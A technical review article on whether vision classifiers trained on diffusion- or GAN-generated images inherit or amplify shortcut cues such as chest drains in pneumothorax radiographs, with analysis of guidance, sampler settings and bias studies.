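# Do vision models inherit shortcuts from synthetic training images?

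## Shortcuts, generated training images and how inheritance is tested

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in a model's training images but is not what the model is meant to recognize. For example, a classifier may identify cows by the grass around them, because most photographs of cows show them in pastures, and then miss a cow on a beach. A model that relies on a shortcut scores well while the cue and the label occur together, but fails when that correlation changes. Researchers have also found such cues in medical images, including pen marks beside skin lesions, hospital-specific markers and the patient's position during the scan.

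Developers now train many vision models on images produced by another model, the generator. The generator learned from real images, which may contain shortcuts. Inheritance occurs when a shortcut passes from those real images through the generator into the downstream model. The downstream model is the classifier, detector or segmentation model that is trained on generated images and then used on real ones. Researchers disagree about how regularly inheritance occurs.

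### The chest drain

A pneumothorax is a lung collapse caused by air leaking into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on a radiograph. Because hospitals take further radiographs after treatment, many images labeled "pneumothorax" in public collections also show a drain. The drain is the shortcut, while the core feature, the visual evidence that a model should use, is the air and the displaced edge of the lung.

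The example comes from *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019). A radiologist on the team reviewed the mistakes of a network trained on CXR14, a collection of 112,120 chest radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the test images for drains. The team measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random positive image a higher score than a random negative one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Since 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected patients who had already been treated. The network did worst on untreated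 pneumothoraces, which can be fatal.

Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, found the same pattern with a different training set, CheXpert, using test sets built to isolate the effect of drains. The test sets shared the same 300 images without pneumothorax and differed only in their 300 pneumothorax images. The AUC was 0.85 when all the pneumothorax images showed drains, 0.81 when half did and 0.77 when none did. On NIH images the same models scored 0.81, 0.74 and 0.66, so the difference between all and none grew from 8 points to about 16. Testing on images from another institution was not enough to expose the drain as a shortcut, because patients there have drains too.

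Suppose a dataset has 1,000 images with pneumothorax, 900 of which show a drain, and 1,000 images without pneumothorax, 100 of which show a drain. An image is aligned if the shortcut agrees with the label (pneumothorax with a drain, or neither) and conflicting if it does not. Shortcut strength, written ρ, is the share of aligned images in a dataset, here 1,800 out of 2,000, or 0.90. A model that relies only on the drain would be 90% accurate on new data of the same make-up, 50% accurate (chance level) on data in which drains are equally common with and without pneumothorax, and 0% accurate on conflicting images alone.

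The label and the shortcut together divide the images into four groups, and worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it is lowest. The drain-only model has a worst-group accuracy of zero, although its overall accuracy is 90%.

### Why networks take shortcuts

In this example, training often settles on the drain even though the core feature predicts the label better. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, describe the usual explanation, simplicity bias, which is the tendency of training to find the easiest rule that fits the data. A rule based on a tube with sharp edges is easier to learn than one based on a faint line at the margin of a lung.

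In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it from the input. For a shortcut in balanced data, predictivity equals ρ. Each of their synthetic examples contains two hidden numbers, one for the shortcut and one for the core feature, and the sign of each number matches the label with a chosen probability. A random embedding spreads the two numbers over a 100-dimensional input. To make the shortcut more available, they multiply its part of the input by a larger factor. This scaling adds no information about the label, so a statistically optimal classifier ignores it. They define shortcut bias as any reliance on the shortcut beyond that of the optimal classifier.

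When the shortcut and the core feature each predicted the label 90% of the time, trained networks relied more on whichever was more available. With enough amplification of the shortcut, they favoured it even when it was the worse predictor. In one setting, the shortcut predicted the label 85% of the time and the core feature 90%, but the shortcut was amplified 64 times as much. In that setting, the bias towards the shortcut grew as the experimenters added layers. Networks with linear units showed little of this bias.

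The same paper has a theoretical account for very wide two-layer networks. In it, a is a feature's availability and μ is a number that rises with the feature's predictivity, ρ (ρ = Φ(μ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution). A network of ReLU units, a common nonlinear type that sets negative values to zero, is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a·μ, while a linear network has no such preference. The proof needs several approximations, and the asymmetry first appears in a ninth-order derivative, so the proof establishes the direction of the bias but gives little information about its size. The product is still useful for thinking about generated images, because a generator can change either factor. It can raise μ by making drains more frequent among pneumothorax images, or raise a by drawing them more crisply than real drains appear.

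Experiments on images gave consistent results. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on images in which the colours of a circle and a square carried the two features. The network over-relied on the shortcut object when it covered four times the area of the core object, even if it was less predictive. They also used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on land or water backgrounds, and held the predictivity of the bird at 0.99. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on images where bird and background conflicted fell far more than it would for an optimal classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its colour restored some of that accuracy.

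A network can rely heavily on a chest drain that is easy to detect, even when the drain is only a mediocre predictor of pneumothorax. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) put together CheXpert training data in which a drain appeared in 75% of the pneumothorax images and 25% of the others. Their DenseNet, a network type common in radiology, reached an AUC of 0.995 on aligned test images and 0.226 on conflicting ones. An AUC that far below 0.5 means that the network usually gave a higher score to a patient with a drain and no pneumothorax than to a patient with a pneumothorax and no drain. The drains in these images were probably easier to spot than drains in routine practice, because Kina and Petersen used a drain classifier to label CheXpert and kept only the images on which it was most confident. Large pretrained image encoders, which they left frozen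 and topped with a small classifier, were less affected but still did worse on conflicting images. One of them, MedSigLIP, scored 0.893 on aligned images and 0.568 on conflicting ones.

That DenseNet had not lost sight of the lung altogether. When Kina and Petersen recalibrated its scores separately for patients with and without drains, the AUC on conflicting images rose from 0.23 to 0.73. Information about the core feature had survived inside the network, and the final classification step was underusing it. (The repair only works if someone knows, for each new patient, whether a drain is present.)

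### How generators make labelled images

The relevant generators are generative adversarial networks (GANs) and diffusion models. A GAN trains two networks against each other, one that produces images and one that classifies images as real or generated. In a class-conditional GAN, the first network takes a random vector z and a label y and returns an image x = G(z, y), so every image comes with a label. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps, guided by a class label or by a text prompt that also serves as the label. The guidance scale (w) controls how strongly the label or prompt influences the result. Radiologists are interested in generated images because of privacy, the cost of expert annotation and the scarcity of some diseases. Manufacturers have little data to train inspection systems on, because a good production line yields few defective parts and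 a new product has yielded none.

Generated images bring two difficulties that can be mistaken for shortcuts. One is the domain gap, the difference between the distribution of generated images and that of the real images on which the downstream model is used. Besnier, Jain and colleagues (2019) measured its effect in *This Dataset Does Not Exist*, an early experiment with BigGAN, then the leading class-conditional GAN. A classifier trained on 13,000 generated images from ten classes classified 70.6% of real test images correctly, compared with 88.4% for the same classifier trained on real images. They attributed the drop mainly to a lack of variety in the generated images. Updating the classifier's normalisation statistics on unlabelled real images, with no further training, recovered about six percentage points.

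The other difficulty is label noise, meaning labels that do not match what the image shows. Besnier and colleagues had to assume that a human would assign each generated image to the class given to the generator. If a diffusion model asked for a small pneumothorax draws a healthy lung, for instance, that assumption fails and the image enters the training set with a wrong label. If the model has still drawn a chest drain, the drain may be the only thing in the image that fits the label.

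After training a model on generated images, many developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a new and usually smaller dataset, here mostly real images. Fine-tuning narrows the domain gap, but if the real images also have the drain correlation, the model can learn the shortcut from them.

### Three routes into the downstream model

The generator can copy the shortcut from its own training images. For example, a generator that faithfully reproduces pneumothorax radiographs also reproduces the chest drains. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) point out in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* that class-conditional generative models represent all the features of a class, both core and spurious, whereas ordinary classifiers tend to pick out mainly the spurious ones. They treat the generative models' use of both kinds of feature as a strength and use the generative model itself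 as the classifier. An ordinary classifier trained on the generator's output doesn't get this benefit, because the images contain both kinds of feature and the classifier can again rely on the easier one.

Copying does not necessarily preserve ρ. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a generator learns from the 2,000 images above and produces a dataset in which ρ is 0.98 instead of 0.90. Conflicting images fall from 100 to 20 per 1,000. A model that reads the lung perfectly beats the drain-only model by ten percentage points on the source data but by only two on the generated data, so learning to use the lung improves training accuracy much less. In the theory above, μ for the drain rises from 1.28 to 2.05, which has the same effect as making the drain 1.6 times as available.

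The generator can also create a shortcut that no source image contained. Generation leaves regularities in an image, which may be invisible to people. If these generator traces differ between the classes, they predict the label in the training set but not on real radiographs.

The last route is mixing real and generated images, which developers often do to remove a shortcut. In the drain example, one could add 800 generated images with pneumothorax but no drain and 800 with a drain but no pneumothorax. All four groups would then hold 900 images, and the drain alone would not predict the label. But none of the generated images with a drain would show pneumothorax, while 90% of the real images with a drain still would. Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, prove that adding generated images to a biased dataset always leaves a correlation of this kind if the two sources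 differ in distribution. This is because adding images does not change the real ones, among which the drain still predicts the label. A model that can tell the sources apart could learn "drain means pneumothorax if the image is real, and the opposite if it is generated", and would be right on 3,400 of the 3,600 training images. In a hospital every image is real, so that model would make the same predictions as the drain-only model that the balancing was meant to prevent.

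### What a test of inheritance needs

Most evaluations of generated training data report accuracy on real test images. If those come from the same hospitals as the source images, they share the shortcut, and accuracy on them cannot show inheritance. Say that a model trained on the source images gets 95% of aligned images right and 65% of conflicting ones, and that a model trained on generated images gets 99% and 29%. The second model depends on the drain far more heavily. On a real test set with ρ = 0.90 both score exactly 92%. With drains balanced across the labels they score 80% and 64%. (These figures too are invented.)

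A proper test therefore needs a test set of real images that breaks the correlation in both positive and negative cases. The test sets of Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues contained pneumothoraces without drains but no drains without pneumothorax, so they could reveal missed cases but not false alarms caused by drains. A recent result looks milder than theirs, perhaps partly because it rests on a different comparison. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) trained simple classifiers on top of MedCLIP, a model that learned from radiographs and medical text, and reported an AUC of 0.840 for NIH images with drains and 0.812 for those without. If they calculated each figure within its own subgroup, as their breakdown of the data suggests, then images with drains were compared only with each other, and the drain could not help to distinguish those with pneumothorax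 from those without. Testing on four groups of equal size, covering each combination of pneumothorax and drain, and reporting worst-group accuracy next to the average would avoid this ambiguity.

The test also needs a known ρ in the source data as a baseline for the generated images. Experimenters can plant a shortcut, as Boland and colleagues did when they added artificial cues to medical images at chosen strengths. With natural shortcuts, someone has to count how often the cue appears, and the counts vary. A radiologist's labels show drains in 80% of the pneumothoraces in one CXR14 test set, while the annotations that Pedersen and colleagues used show them in 1,692 out of 2,665, or 63%. The share can be even lower in other hospitals' data. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray*, a retrospective study of intensive and emergency care,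 cites an earlier dataset in which about half of the pneumothorax images showed a drain.

The next step is to measure ρ in the generated data, because the generator may have strengthened, weakened or dropped the shortcut. Labeling many thousands of generated radiographs by hand is impractical, so this requires an automatic drain detector. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes one with 100% sensitivity and 97.1% accuracy on held-out images from NEATX, a set of manual drain annotations. However, NEATX covers only images with pneumothorax, so those scores don't show how well the detector works on images without it. Detection may be unreliable on those images. Pedersen and colleagues used a different detector for CXR14 images without pneumothorax, and three of the five images they inspected by eye had the label "no drain" despite a clearly visible drain.

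When ρ is high, even a small detector error rate can badly distort its estimate. If a detector is wrong on 3% of images in either direction, a generated dataset with 20 conflicting images per 1,000 will appear to have about 49, most of them mistakes. A rise in ρ from 0.90 to 0.98 would look like a rise from about 0.88 to 0.95. A detector trained on real radiographs may also do worse on generated ones, so it is worth checking it against a hand-labelled sample of the generated images.

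Finally, the test needs a control model with the same architecture, trained on the same number of source images instead of generated ones. The control will usually have learned the shortcut too, so the test must compare how strongly the two models depend on it. Low accuracy on conflicting images is not enough to show stronger dependence, because the domain gap also lowers accuracy. The BigGAN classifier lost 18 points on real images this way, with no planted shortcut. If the control scores 95% on aligned images and 65% on conflicting ones, and the downstream model scores 80% and 50%, the difference is 30 points for both models. This suggests a domain gap and a shortcut of roughly unchanged strength. Downstream scores of 94% and 40% would instead point to a stronger shortcut. Where the budget allows, a second generator trained on source images with ρ = 0.50 helps to separate the routes, since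 a drain shortcut in a model trained only on that generator's images cannot be a copy of a correlation in the source.

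## The view that generators copy shortcuts and strengthen them

Developers train a generator to reproduce the distribution of a set of real images, including the correlations in them. The training treats a chest drain the same way as a collapsed lung, because both tend to appear in images labelled "pneumothorax". We should therefore expect the generator to copy shortcuts. The claim that it also strengthens them, making ρ higher in the generated images than in the real ones, needs a further argument. The usual one is that generators favour common cases over rare ones.

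### Why copying is the expected result

One can make the argument fairly precise for diffusion models. During training, the network receives a real image with noise added and has to recover the clean image, with squared error as the loss. The output with the lowest expected error is an average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, each weighted by its probability given the label. In the running example, 900 of the 1,000 pneumothorax images show a drain, so those images get nine tenths of the weight when the noise is very heavy.

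Subtracting the noisy image from that average and dividing by the noise variance gives the score, which points in the direction in which the image's probability rises fastest. The sampler, which turns noise into a new image, follows the score at every step. If the scores were exact and the steps infinitely small, the finished images would have the same ρ as the source.

A generator can therefore strengthen a shortcut only through an error or a deliberate change to the procedure. Errors may well be largest on images that conflict with the shortcut. Only 100 of the pneumothorax images lack a drain, so a network that cannot fit every image gains more by fitting the other 900. The main deliberate change is guidance, which pushes each image harder towards its label and so favours typical images by design.

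### Using the tendency to find shortcuts

Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusing DeBias*, built a method on the assumption that generators copy shortcuts and strengthen them. The method is meant to stop a classifier from relying on a shortcut that nobody has labelled. Many methods for this problem first train a deliberately biased classifier, then treat the training images it gets wrong as the ones that conflict with the shortcut. But a network trained on the real images soon memorises the few conflicting ones and stops getting them wrong. Ciranni and colleagues avoided this by training the biased classifier only on generated images.

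One of their test cases was Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on land or water backgrounds. It has 4,795 training images and a ρ of 0.95, which leaves about 240 conflicting images. They trained a class-conditional diffusion model on Waterbirds from scratch, at a resolution of 64 × 64 pixels, for 150,000 iterations. They withheld the class label in a small share of the iterations so that the network also learned to denoise images without it, which guidance requires. They then generated 1,000 images per class and trained a DenseNet, which they call the bias amplifier, on those images alone.

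The next step was to run the amplifier on the real training images. In one version of the method, an image counts as conflicting if the amplifier misclassifies it and its loss is more than three standard deviations above the average. The training set is divided into groups by class label and by whether an image counts as conflicting, and the final classifier is trained with group DRO, which concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest loss. The other version forms no groups and multiplies each image's loss by L_amp / (L_amp + L_final), where L_amp is the amplifier's loss on that image and L_final is the loss of the classifier in training. A landbird on water usually has a high L_amp, so it gets a weight close to 1, while a landbird on land gets a weight close to 0.

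Both versions improved on ordinary training in all four of the main tests:

| Test set and measure | Ordinary training | With groups | With weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | 62.6% | 90.8% | 91.6% |
| BFFHQ, accuracy on conflicting images | 60.1% | 74.7% | 70.9% |
| BAR, average accuracy | 51.9% | 70.4% | 72.8% |
| ImageNet-A, average accuracy | 30.3% | 39.8% | 37.5% |

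BFFHQ contains faces labelled young or old, with gender as the shortcut, and BAR contains actions in stereotypical settings. ImageNet-A contains difficult photographs, used here to test models trained on a different set. On Waterbirds, group DRO with the true group labels reached 91.4%, so the amplifier's predictions were about as useful as correct annotations.

This is good evidence of inheritance. The amplifier trained on no real Waterbirds images, yet it depended on the background strongly enough to sort real images by it. Even when the amplifier trained on only 100 generated images, the final classifier reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.3%.

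The work by Ciranni and colleagues is much weaker evidence that generators strengthen shortcuts than that they copy them. They argue that when ρ is about 0.95 or higher, the generator mostly learns the images that go with the shortcut instead of the class as a whole. Two annotators looked for the shortcut in each generated image, and the researchers counted the words in captions written by a model, BLIP-2. "Land" and "water" came up often, alongside "bird". However, the March 2025 text of the paper gives no ρ for the generated images. A faithful copy of Waterbirds would have about 50 conflicting images in every 1,000, and its captions would produce nearly the same word counts. In their conference slides, Ciranni and colleagues call the idea a hypothesis, but on their poster they present it as an established property of diffusion models and cite two earlier papers by other groups.

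The project page for *Diffusing DeBias* states that training the amplifier on generated images works significantly better than training it on real ones. This doesn't settle whether the generator strengthens the shortcut or only copies it. An amplifier that never sees the real images can't memorise them, whatever the ρ of its own training set, so even a large improvement could occur with copying alone.

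The amplifier's mistakes also don't come only from the shortcut. Ciranni and colleagues applied the method with groups to CIFAR-10, a standard image set with no planted shortcut, and accuracy rose slightly, from 83.3% to 84.2%. They attribute this to the amplifier picking out difficult images, which then receive more attention. They also report that it told aligned images from conflicting ones with 89% accuracy on Waterbirds and 96% on BFFHQ. If those are plain accuracies over the whole training set, calling every image aligned would do better, scoring 95% and 99.5%.

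### How guidance can strengthen a shortcut

Guidance uses two scores from the same network, one computed with the label y and one without it, and moves the image further in the direction in which they differ:

guided score = s(x | y) + w · [s(x | y) − s(x)]

Here x is the image at its current stage and w is the guidance scale. At w = 0 there is no guidance. (Much image-generation software uses 1 + w as its scale, so that a setting of 1 means no guidance.)

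A score is the gradient of a log-probability, so the bracket is the gradient of log p(x | y) − log p(x). By Bayes' rule, that difference equals log p(y | x) − log p(y). The last term does not depend on the image and drops out of the gradient. The guided score is therefore the gradient of log p(x | y) + w · log p(y | x), and it corresponds to a density proportional to

p(x | y) · p(y | x)^w

The first factor is the distribution the generator learned for the class. The second is the probability that an ideal classifier would assign to the label given the image, raised to the power w. Guidance thus favours images that are easy to classify, which can include images that contain a shortcut.

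Suppose that a generator has learned from the 2,000 radiographs of the running example, with two balanced classes and ρ = 0.90, and is now drawing a pneumothorax. Suppose also that the image is still so noisy that it reveals only whether there is a drain. Without guidance, the odds of a drain are 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1. An ideal classifier that could see only the drain would give "pneumothorax" a probability of 0.9 if there is one and 0.1 if there isn't. At w = 1 the odds become 0.9 × 0.9 to 0.1 × 0.1, which is 81 to 1. In general the odds are 9 to the power 1 + w:

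| Guidance scale w | Odds of aligned to conflicting | ρ | Conflicting images per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 1 | 0.900 | 100 |
| 1 | 81 to 1 | 0.988 | 12 |
| 2 | 729 to 1 | 0.9986 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 6,561 to 1 | 0.9998 | 0.15 |

A weak correlation also grows, but more slowly. At w = 1, a ρ of 0.60 becomes 0.69. A ρ of 0.50 stays at 0.50, because a cue that is uncorrelated with the label doesn't change p(y | x).

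Suppose instead that the collapsed lung is already unmistakable when the drain becomes visible. The ideal classifier then gives p(y | x) = 1 with or without a drain, so ρ remains 0.90 at any guidance scale. Between these two cases, the effect is partial. If the visible signs of the lung favour pneumothorax by 9:1, as strongly as a drain would, the classifier gives a probability of 0.988 with a drain and 0.5 without one. At w = 1, the odds rise from 9:1 to about 18:1, and ρ rises to about 0.947. How much guidance strengthens a shortcut therefore depends on whether the shortcut or the core feature becomes visible first.

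The same factor also favours images with a clear core feature. A radiograph with an obvious collapse has a higher p(y | x) than one with an ambiguous lung edge, so guidance can make both the shortcut and the core feature more pronounced.

Real samplers follow this idealised account only roughly. The learned scores are approximations, and even with exact scores, the formula describes a separate density for each noise level. Those densities are not noisy versions of one common distribution, so a sampler that follows the guided scores from one level to the next need not produce images distributed as p(x | y) · p(y | x)^w.

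### What guidance did in experiments

To find out what guidance does in practice, one has to hold the trained generator fixed and change only the sampler's settings, as Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) did in *How I Met Your Bias*. They generated a fixed number of images for each class and estimated ρ as the share that an automatic judge classified as aligned. Each verdict is a yes-or-no trial, so the share has a standard binomial confidence interval.

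The simplest dataset, Biased MNIST, contains handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. Each digit is assigned a colour, and a chosen share of its images have that colour as their background. The judge for this dataset only has to find the colour nearest to the background's average. For faces, the judge was LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. It was asked whether the person was male, and images without a clearly visible face were discarded.

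ρ rose with the guidance scale. On a two-class version of Biased MNIST with a ρ of 0.90, it was below the ρ of the data at low guidance and above it at high guidance. With one of the samplers, the values that Roos and colleagues plot span roughly 0.78 to 0.95 as w goes from 0 to 10. The direction agrees with the derivation, but the values don't. The formula gives 0.90 without guidance and more than 0.999 from w = 3 on, so the real generator both started and ended lower.

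Another departure appeared with all ten digits and a very high guidance scale of 12. The background colours of the digits 0 to 5 became more frequent, as expected, but those of 6 to 8 became too rare, and 9 lost its grey background altogether. Roos and colleagues attributed this to guidance pushing images away from the average of all classes, which is close to grey, and towards the extremes of the colour range, where the colours of 0 to 5 lie. They concluded that ten colours were unsuitable for studying guidance and used two classes, red and green, instead.

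The way they calculated the score without a label in this experiment probably contributed. They averaged the scores of all classes in fixed proportions, whereas the exact calculation weights each class by its probability given the current image, p(y | x). Guidance with the exact weights fades once an image clearly belongs to its class, but with fixed weights it continues. The exact weights would therefore have left guidance with little further effect on a nine with a recognisably grey background. In the drain example, guidance with fixed weights would keep strengthening the drain even after the collapsed lung had made the label clear.

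The face dataset, BFFHQ, showed the same upward trend, but it is harder to tell whether the shortcut ended up stronger than in the source. Roos and colleagues give the dataset's ρ as 0.95 in their text and one figure caption, but as 0.995 in two other captions. Ciranni and colleagues, who share two members with that team, give 0.995. If a generated set had a ρ of 0.97, its shortcut would be stronger than the source's if the true value is 0.95, but weaker if it is 0.995.

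Ciranni and colleagues also varied guidance, but measured only its effect on the final, corrected classifier. With the grouping version of their method, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.9% at w = 0, 90.8% at w = 1, 89.3% at w = 2 and 89.6% at w = 3. Accuracy peaked at w = 1 in both versions of the method. It should have kept rising if guidance made the amplifier steadily more biased and a more biased amplifier were always more useful. The project page for *Diffusing DeBias* recommends much higher scales, from 7 to 15, which doesn't fit these results, although the published comparison stops at 5. The fairly good accuracy without guidance suggests that ordinary copying was enough to make the amplifier depend strongly on the background.

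### The number of steps and added noise

Sampler settings matter as well as guidance. A sampler divides the path from noise to image into a finite number of steps, and some samplers add a little fresh noise before each step. Developers usually choose the number of steps and the amount of added noise for speed and image quality, but Roos and colleagues found that these choices also change ρ.

On ten-class Biased MNIST with a ρ of 0.90, images made in few steps had a weaker shortcut than the data, and images made in many steps had a stronger one. The plotted values for a single trained generator range from about 0.7 to about 0.95 across different numbers of steps and periods of added noise. The pattern held with two colours planted at once, one on each half of the background. The left colour had a ρ of 0.90 in the data and ranged from about 0.84 to 0.94 in the output, while the right colour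 had 0.70 and ranged from about 0.62 to 0.74.

Added noise had the opposite effect to the one they had predicted. They expected it to knock the sampler off its usual path and produce more of the rare images. Instead, more noise meant a higher ρ, which Roos and colleagues describe as surprising in their conference slides. Their tentative explanation is that most paths lead to aligned images, so a random jump from one path to another is more likely to end on one of those. This requires jumps towards aligned images to be more probable than jumps away from them, which they assume and do not test. (One sentence in the paper's appendix still recommends noise as a way of reducing the shortcut, against its own results.)

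Fresh noise made almost no difference at noise levels above 40 or below 5, on a scale that falls from 80 at the start to 0 in the finished image. This is presumably because the background colour was still undecided above 40 and already fixed below 5. In a sample of ten images that Roos and colleagues followed through the process, colour was the first feature to appear. One could guess most of the final colours once the noise had fallen to about 15, when the images were still very noisy. The derivation above predicts the largest effect in this situation, where the shortcut is visible and the core feature is not. Roos and colleagues caution that this observation may be peculiar to Biased MNIST, and they did not repeat it on other data.

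They attribute the effect of the number of steps to numerical errors that a sampler with few steps makes early on. The errors carry some images away from the common cases, and the later steps turn these images into plausible but rare ones. This explanation can't be complete, because the number of steps hardly affected ρ in the small generators when they added no noise, although a short run without added noise makes numerical errors too. In Stable Diffusion, a large text-to-image model, the number of steps mattered even without added noise.

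These results make it hard to say which ρ the generator has learned. Roos and colleagues suggest using the value that ρ approaches as the number of steps grows very large and numerical errors vanish. But on two-class Biased MNIST, sampling without guidance or added noise gave about 0.78 with either 6 or 200 steps, well below the data's 0.90. On the ten-class version, combining added noise with many steps raised ρ above the data's value. In theory, sampling with and without added noise should give the same distribution if the scores are exact and the steps are small enough. The results differed, so at least one of those conditions failed, and a claim that a generator strengthens the shortcut is incomplete without the sampler settings.

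The experiment closest to practice used Stable Diffusion 2.1 with the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer". Roos and colleagues treated "male" as the aligned value and varied the number of steps from 6 to 250. The share of men ranged from 0.949 to 0.987 and tended to rise with the number of steps. The number of women therefore fell from 51 to 13 in every 1,000 images, a large change for a classifier trained on them. The difference of about four percentage points is too large to be chance, since even the smallest sample, with 673 images, has a margin of error of about one percentage point.

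Fewer steps give rougher images, so part of this trend could have come from the judge making more mistakes on rough images. To test for this, the researchers added noise to real BFFHQ faces, and the judge still identified gender accurately. They also scored the lawyer portraits with a measure of image quality that predicts human preferences. Quality stopped improving after relatively few steps, while the share of men kept rising. Someone who chose the number of steps by how good the images looked would not notice this increase.

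### Stronger than what?

We can't tell from the lawyer figures whether Stable Diffusion strengthened the correlation in its training data, because nobody knows the comparable figure for that data. Roos and colleagues make this point themselves and extend it to much of the literature. For example, Bianchi and colleagues (2023) compared Stable Diffusion's images with real-world statistics to show that it reproduces social stereotypes. If a generator draws 98% of lawyers as men and the profession is far more balanced, the generator may have exaggerated an imbalance in its training images, or it may have accurately copied a set of web images that was already 98% male. The first problem calls for changing the sampler or the training procedure, and the second for changing the collection of images.

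Comparing a generator's output with its training data can also mislead. Roos and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, who compared the gender ratio in Stable Diffusion's output with the ratio in its training set. The generator appeared to have strengthened gender stereotypes, but most of this effect disappeared when Seshadri and colleagues allowed for differences between the training captions and the test prompts. The captions were detailed, while the prompts were short and did not mention gender, so the two ratios came from different kinds of image.

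The clearest evidence for strengthening therefore comes from Biased MNIST, where the experimenters set ρ themselves and the generated images are easy to judge, but this evidence is also the least realistic. A coloured background fills most of the image and forms early in sampling. A chest drain is a thin line that may not appear until late, though probably before the faint edge of a collapsed lung, so guidance could affect the drain less than it affects a coloured background.

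Neither team showed how a change in ρ affects a downstream model. Roos and colleagues trained no classifiers, and Ciranni and colleagues did not report ρ. An experiment could test this by using one generator to produce training sets of equal size at several guidance scales, measuring ρ in each set, training a classifier on each, and testing the classifiers on real images from all four groups. Accuracy on conflicting images might fall as ρ rises. However, guidance also makes the core feature clearer, so a classifier trained on images with an obvious collapsed lung might depend on the drain less than ρ alone would suggest.

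## The view that inheritance is irregular and can reverse

In 2024 two research teams trained downstream models on growing amounts of generated images and measured how the models' biases changed. Some biases grew, as both teams had worried they would, but others shrank, and many went up and down without a clear trend. These results support the view that inheritance depends on the dataset, the generator and the downstream model, and that generated images sometimes weaken a shortcut.

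"Bias" in these studies is a broader term than "shortcut". It often means that a model works less well for one group of people than for another, which can happen even if the model doesn't use any cue in place of the label. A search engine may do badly on photographs of older people simply because its training data included few of them. Some of the evidence therefore bears only indirectly on whether models inherit shortcuts.

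### Replacing photographs with generated images

Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, simulated a web that gradually fills with generated images. They started with the 2,772,289 images they could still download from CC3M, a collection of captioned web images. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate an image from each caption, then replaced 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the original images with generated ones. They trained OpenCLIP on each mixture. OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text. The captions stayed the same, so any change had to come from the images.

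The models' general ability to find the right image for a caption hardly changed, even when every training image was generated. To look for bias, Chen and colleagues compared groups of people on three measures. The retrieval gap is the difference in how often the right image appears among the top five results. Self-similarity is how tightly the model clusters a group's images, since tight clusters suggest that it saw few varied examples. Person preference is how often an image of, say, a white person matches "a photo of a person" better than "a photo of a white person". As the share of generated images rose, the differences between groups changed as follows:

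| Attribute | Retrieval, CC3M | Retrieval, COCO | Self-similarity | Person preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | narrowed | no clear trend | narrowed | no clear trend |
| Age | widened | not tested | narrowed | no clear trend |
| Skin tone | unchanged | no clear trend | not tested | not tested |
| Ethnicity | no clear trend | not tested | no clear trend | no clear trend |

Age is the most informative row, because the same models became more biased on one measure and less biased on another. Gender bias in retrieval fell on CC3M images but showed no trend on images from COCO, a smaller set of everyday scenes. Some of the irregularity may therefore come from the measurements. *From Global to Local* (2025), a study of how social bias passes from CLIP models to systems built on them, also reports that the measured bias in CLIP depends on the data used to measure it.

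The parallel test on COCO comes closer to testing for shortcuts. Chen and colleagues trained two captioning models, ClipCap and a plain Transformer, on the same series of mixtures and scored their captions with a metric called LIC. To compute it, they masked every word that names a person's gender or skin tone, such as "woman", and trained a classifier to guess that attribute from the remaining words. The score is the classifier's success on the model's captions minus its success on human ones. A high score means that the model's captions tie gender or skin tone to the setting or activity more closely than human captions do.

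| Generated share | ClipCap, gender | ClipCap, skin tone | Transformer, gender | Transformer, skin tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.6 | 1.1 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 1.9 | 7.6 | 1.6 |
| 40% | 5.1 | 1.6 | 6.1 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 3.9 | 1.6 | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| 100% | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Chen and colleagues highlight the rise in ClipCap's skin-tone score from 1.1 to 3.1, which they think may reflect Stable Diffusion exaggerating links between skin tone and setting already in COCO. More than half of that rise came when the share of generated images went from 80 to 100%, where the captions also became much worse (BLEU-4, a measure of overlap with human captions, fell from 30.7 to 23.8). The Transformer's gender score more than doubled with the first 20% of generated images, then fell below its starting value. It is hard to think of a simple account of inheritance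 that would predict this reversal.

### Two explanations for the mixed results

Chen and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that the bias was already in the data. In the CC3M validation images, annotators counted 3,166 people with lighter skin and 318 with darker skin. The counts for COCO are 9,873 and 1,096, so about nine in ten people in both sets have lighter skin. If Stable Diffusion's output is similarly skewed, replacing photographs with generated images changes little.

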